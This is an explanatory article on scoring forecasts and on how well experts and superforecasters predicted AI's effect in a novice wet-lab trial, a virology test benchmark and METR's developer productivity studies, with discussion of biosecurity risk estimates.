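Organisers collect forecasts before any forecaster can know the outcome. When the forecast is of a number, such as the percentage of assisted novices who will succeed, they often ask each forecaster for several percentiles. If someone's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 5%, 20% and 45%, they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below 20% and has an 80% chance of being between 5% and 45%. The range matters because two people who both expect 20% may differ greatly in how sure they are.

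Organisers usually summarise a group's forecasts with the median, since a few extreme answers barely affect it. They may also give the range that contains the middle half of the forecasts. That range measures disagreement between forecasters, which can be small even when each of them is very uncertain. For example, they could all answer close to 20% while each thought that anything from 2% to 60% was possible.

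A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of a laboratory trial with newer models, and to estimate the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak given each of several possible results. The forecasters thus recorded in advance how much each result should change their risk estimates, which makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards.

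Conditional forecasts also let people check whether their beliefs fit together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a trial will show a match, a 60% chance that the developer will add safeguards if it does, and a 10% chance that it will add them otherwise. The overall chance of new safeguards should then be

$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.20$$

If the same person has separately put it at 50%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

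Organisers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. A forecaster who gives a higher risk under the condition doesn't necessarily think the condition would cause the outcome. For example, a trial in which novices do very well might raise someone's estimate of outbreak risk partly because it suggests that AI is improving quickly in general.

### Scoring a range

The usual way to score percentiles is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, in which lower is better. If $f$ is the forecast for percentile $q$ (written as 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9) and $y$ is the outcome, the loss is

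$$L_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y - f) & \text{if } y \ge f \\ (1 - q)\,(f - y) & \text{if } y < f \end{cases}$$

Suppose that 8% of the novices succeed, and two people had made these forecasts:

| Percentile | First forecast | Loss | Second forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 5% | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 2% | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 |
| 50th | 20% | 0.5 × 12 = 6.0 | 10% | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| 90th | 45% | 0.1 × 37 = 3.7 | 30% | 0.1 × 22 = 2.2 |
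| Total | | 10.0 | | 3.8 |

The second forecaster wins, mainly because their middle estimate was only 2 points too high instead of 12.

The weights encourage forecasters to report what they believe. At the 90th percentile, a forecaster loses 0.9 for every point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, but only 0.1 for every point by which it falls short. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected loss by giving the number they think the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. Setting it higher to be safe adds a small loss nearly every time, while setting it too low occasionally adds a large one.

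### What one trial can tell us about a forecaster

The same two forecasts would have scored very differently if the trial had produced a different result. The table adds a third forecaster, who was almost certain the result would be about 10%.

| Forecast (10th, 50th, 90th percentiles) | Loss if 8% succeed | Loss if 16% succeed | Loss if 30% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 45% | 10.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
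| 2%, 10%, 30% | 3.8 | 5.8 | 12.8 |
| 9%, 10%, 11% | 2.2 | 8.2 | 29.2 |

With an outcome of 8%, the third forecaster scores best, even though the outcome falls outside their range. They might have had good reasons for their confidence or might have been lucky, and one result isn't enough to tell which.

Chance also affects the outcome. If 6 of 75 assisted novices succeed, the observed rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%. Another trial of the same model with similar people might have found 16%, in which case the first two forecasters would have scored almost the same.

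Parry and colleagues ranked their forecasters on 12 questions using s-scores, another method for scoring percentiles. Twelve questions about one trial are far from 12 independent tests of a forecaster, because someone who correctly expects AI to help very little in that trial will tend to do well on most of them.

A single trial can still show that a group of forecasters made a large error in the same direction, and it can count strongly against a forecaster who had almost ruled out the actual result. Organisers need results from many separate trials to tell whether a person's ranges are generally too narrow. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges should miss about one outcome in five, so one miss means little. If a forecaster's ranges missed six out of ten independent outcomes, overconfidence would be a far better explanation than bad luck, because a well-calibrated forecaster would have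 that many misses less than 1% of the time.

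## How accurate have forecasts of AI's help to people been?

Very few numerical forecasts of how much AI would help people have been tested in a trial. The best-documented case is a laboratory trial with novices in the summer of 2025. Another is a trial with experienced software developers earlier that year. In both cases, every group of forecasters expected AI to help much more than it did. But when biologists and forecasters predicted how soon a model would match top virologists on a written test, the dates they gave were years too late.

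### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the novice trial for Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of practical experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a subject related to biology, so many already knew some of the science. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off.

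Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a description of what to produce, but nobody told them how to produce it. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Of the trial's five tasks, the three core ones were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. The main measure, fixed in advance, was the share of people who completed all three. The single-task percentages come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial.

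| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was not statistically significant. No single task showed a significant difference either, although growing cells came close (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew the cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without it, a significant difference. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner.

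The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who starts a task early tends to be ahead at every later step.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the model) ran from 0.74 to 2.62. An increase of that size would turn a 20% success rate into about 28%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It suggests that AI probably helped a little and almost certainly didn't triple novices' chances.

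The trial measured uplift, but no experts attempted the tasks, so it can't directly show how much of the gap between novices and experts AI closed. An approximate 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the main measure runs from 10 percentage points worse to 7 better. If experts would have completed all three tasks 90% of the time, which is only a guess, even a 7-point gain would have closed about 8% of the gap. The same guess gives about 39% for growing cells alone.

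### What 77 forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecast for the share of people completing all three core tasks, along with the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

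| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| The researchers' own planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

Only nine novices completed the core tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without it. For the group with AI, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the forecasters' error. If 27% of such novices could complete the tasks, the probability of four or fewer successes would be less than one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about one in 280. The forecasts for the group without AI are much easier to defend, because if the true rate were 12%, five or fewer would succeed about 9% of the time.

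The lack of a significant difference between the groups is weaker evidence. If the true success rates had been 12% and 27%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 70% of the time using the researchers' one-sided test. The trial was less sensitive than planned because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet group's success rate, they had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

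The forecasters overestimated how well novices would do with or without AI, but it is less clear how much they overestimated AI's help. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the trial's results. But the medians also imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval for the ratio (0.24 to 2.62). Multiplying the actual success rate without AI by the forecasters' ratio gives a forecast of about 15% for the group with AI. On that basis, 12 of the 22 points of error came from overestimating how well novices would do in general, and the rest came from overestimating AI's help.

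The virologists were the least accurate group on both percentages, but they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third. For the core tasks, the pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), so the virologists may have been the most accurate group on AI's proportional effect. That is a generous reading, because the one-third figure comes from dividing one median by another, which doesn't give any individual's forecast, and there were only 17 virologists. They clearly misjudged how well beginners would do in a laboratory.

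The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for people with AI (P = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew their sample at random to test how stable the ranking was, superforecasters were lowest, biosecurity experts next and virologists highest in more than 75% of the draws. Of the 15 people with the best scores across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. This is a reason to include experienced forecasters when asking about a trial, but it is only weak evidence that they understand AI in laboratories better than virologists do, because all 12 questions were about the same trial.

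The share of people who complete all three core tasks can't exceed the share who complete the hardest one, so a forecast of 27% for all three implies at least 27% for each. Only 16% of people with AI assembled the DNA, and 18% produced the virus. Forecasters might have noticed how much they were assuming if they had estimated each task separately.

The researchers made the same mistake despite consulting experts and running pilot tests. Small pilots are a poor guide to such numbers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes one in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a simpler three-day task. Participants who got stuck could ask a specialist for help, unlike those in the Active Site trial. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five without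 it. Using these results to forecast the Active Site trial would have meant predicting 60% success with AI and 20% without it.

### Too slow about the model

A few months earlier, forecasters had made the opposite error in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters predicted when AI would reach various capabilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants thought this would happen only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, to compare models with the teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025.

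The event happened within months of the participants' answers, so their forecasts were too late by roughly five years or more. They probably missed a second event too, since the institute considers it likely that models had also reached the level it had specified on long written questions about biological threats. Experts and generalists both gave dates that were too late, so whatever made superforecasters do better on the laboratory trial didn't help them here.

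The two forecasts erred in opposite directions. The first was about a model answering questions, while the second was about a person who had to do the work with access to a model. The two errors together therefore don't show that people can't predict AI.

A forecaster can underestimate a model and still overestimate how well novices will do with it. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a model gives usable advice on 50% of laboratory problems and that a novice can turn usable advice into a working experiment 60% of the time. The forecaster will expect the novice to succeed 30% of the time. If the true figures are 80% and 10%, the novice will succeed 8% of the time, which is 22 points below the forecast, even though the forecaster underestimated the model by 30 points.

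The surveys had different samples, so they don't show that any one person made both mistakes, but one mistake may have led to the other. The o3 result came out before the second survey, and anyone who had just learned that a model could match the best virologists had good reason to expect it to help beginners. People may have corrected their view of the model and then read too much into its score. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, wrote for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, that the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from test scores alone.

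### What got lost between the model and the bench

Hong and colleagues think the laboratory results were poor partly because novices lacked manual practice, which a chatbot can't give them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because people learning to keep cells alive would rather watch someone do it.

But the results for the individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people normally learn it beside an experienced colleague. It was by far the easiest of the core tasks, and the one where AI seemed to help most. Assembling DNA involves much planning that people can do on a screen, where a language model ought to be useful, yet it was the only task on which the group with AI had the lower success rate.

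Hong and colleagues report that the models in their trial often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that the models quickly gave answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

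Researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND later analyzed the participants' conversations with the models, and their findings support this (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They concluded that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical know-how was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

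In the earlier accuracy equation, $a$ was low for at least one of the tasks that mattered most, even though the same generation of models was beating virologists on a written test. The test score was correct, but the novices also needed the models to plan a job from scratch in response to questions the novices had worded themselves.

How people used the models is harder to assess. Two in five never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong, and some barely used the models at all. Righetti argues that many participants may have been slow to learn how to get good help, so the trial would underestimate what skilled users could do. He may be right, but people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less, so if lack of practice was the problem, more use of the same kind didn't fix it.

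### Developers who thought they were faster

The second trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), studied 16 experienced programmers and no novices. They worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the Cursor code editor with Anthropic's Claude models of early 2025.

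Becker and colleagues also described the design and the developers in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, then asked them to predict the result. The experts could earn $50 or more for an accurate prediction. For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result work out as follows.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | 62 |
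| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the developers 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower. Everyone, including the developers, had expected it to make them faster. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, even though many of them had gained dozens of hours of practice with the tools.

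They had a fairly good idea of which jobs would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for those without it. But they couldn't judge how much difference AI made, probably because nobody ever does the same job both ways and compares the two.

The novices who used AI in the laboratory were less easily misled about its help than the developers were. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that it was helping them, while the novices without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Perhaps this is because a dead dish of cells is hard to overlook, whereas a developer who spends half an hour correcting a model's code still ends up with working code. Either way, asking people how much a model helps is a bad substitute for a trial, whether or not they have used it.

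Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and used it when it didn't help. They already knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and complicated. The models lacked information about each project's unwritten habits. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of the code AI suggested, and most reported making major changes to clean up what they kept.

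Several of these reasons apply to experts but not to novices. A newcomer to a project doesn't have five years of familiarity with it for AI to interfere with, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains for people working on unfamiliar or new software. The trial is therefore not evidence that AI slows beginners down. It is still relevant to forecasts that compare assisted novices with assisted experts, because forecasters usually assume that AI helps experts, and the experts in this trial worked more slowly with AI than without it.

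### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

AI tools improved quickly, so METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Unlike the first experiment's results, the raw results suggest that AI sped developers up. It cut the time per job by 18% among returning developers (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and by 4% among new ones (15% faster to 9% slower).

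METR doesn't trust these numbers. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which the researchers had forbidden AI. The study was therefore most likely to miss the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers from taking part. The recorded times are doubtful too, because some developers ran several AI agents at once and switched to other work while they waited.

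METR believes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates what the speed-up would be if the data included the people and tasks missing from it. Under assumptions that deliberately favour AI, the estimate is about 20%, compared with about 6% in the recorded data. Its author says the 20% figure isn't a best guess.

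The economists and machine-learning specialists predicted a speed-up of almost 40% with the tools of early 2025. The estimate for the later experiment is about half that, even with better tools and generous assumptions. Newer models may still produce the predicted speed-up, but that would not make the forecasts accurate for the early-2025 tools they were about.

These two trials can't show how large forecasting errors usually are, because both became well known partly for their surprising results, and trials that turn out as expected attract less attention. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to AI. One reason may be that people assume a treatment has an effect when they hear that researchers have organised a large trial of it.

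Some predictions about people using AI have come close, including those by Agarwal and colleagues in the fact-checking research. They had first measured how similar people responded to the same AI, whereas the forecasters in the laboratory and developer trials had to rely mostly on judgement, test scores and studies of other tasks. Anyone without such measurements should probably shrink their first guess at AI's effect considerably. For a long practical task, even halving it may not be enough, since half the median forecast would still have been too high in both trials.

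### Second thoughts, and forecasts for the next trial

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the trial's results and each other's answers, and asked them to forecast again. Sixty-five of the original 77 people replied.

Most of the questions in both surveys were about what the trial meant for biological risk. At first, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the results, 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

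That is a modest change for a result that surprised most of them, but it is defensible because a trial of novices using mid-2025 models provides little evidence about trained people or about 2028 models.

The forecasters also said that their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat in 2026 found a larger effect, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it. There is reason to doubt that they would change their minds by that much. In the institute's earlier study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a similar epidemic at 0.3%, and said it would be 1.5% if a model matched the top team of virologists. A model had already matched that team, yet when the institute surveyed the second group later that year, their median was 0.3% again.

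Several things could explain this. The second group included different people, the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, and some of its members may have known about o3's score and decided that it didn't matter much. But a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily describe what people will believe once the condition comes true.

After seeing the trial's results, forecasters predicted how novices with AI would do in a repeat with newer models. The median forecast was that 7% would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030. As of autumn 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat, so these forecasts can't yet be checked.

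The forecasters agreed closely about 2026, even though four successes among 77 people in the first trial are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%. But the 15 or so forecasters had just seen that result and one another's answers, and they changed their minds in the same direction for the same reason. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

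The forecasts also look low. They imply that about a year of progress would add less than two percentage points to the success rate, and that five years would roughly double it. The forecasters had just learned that they had expected too much, and the simplest correction was to start from 5% and add a little. But if bad advice from the models caused many of the failures in 2025, as the analysis of the transcripts suggests, models that give better advice could raise the success rate much faster. A result of 15% or more in a repeat with 2026 models would not be very surprising. Another 5% would not be very surprising either, because better advice on assembling DNA doesn't help someone who then fails to produce the virus.

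A repeat study of the same size might not settle the matter either. Among 77 people, 1 to 10 successes would be unsurprising if the true success rate with AI is 7%, and 3 to 14 if the rate is 11%. Seven successes would therefore be roughly consistent with the forecasts for both 2026 and 2030.
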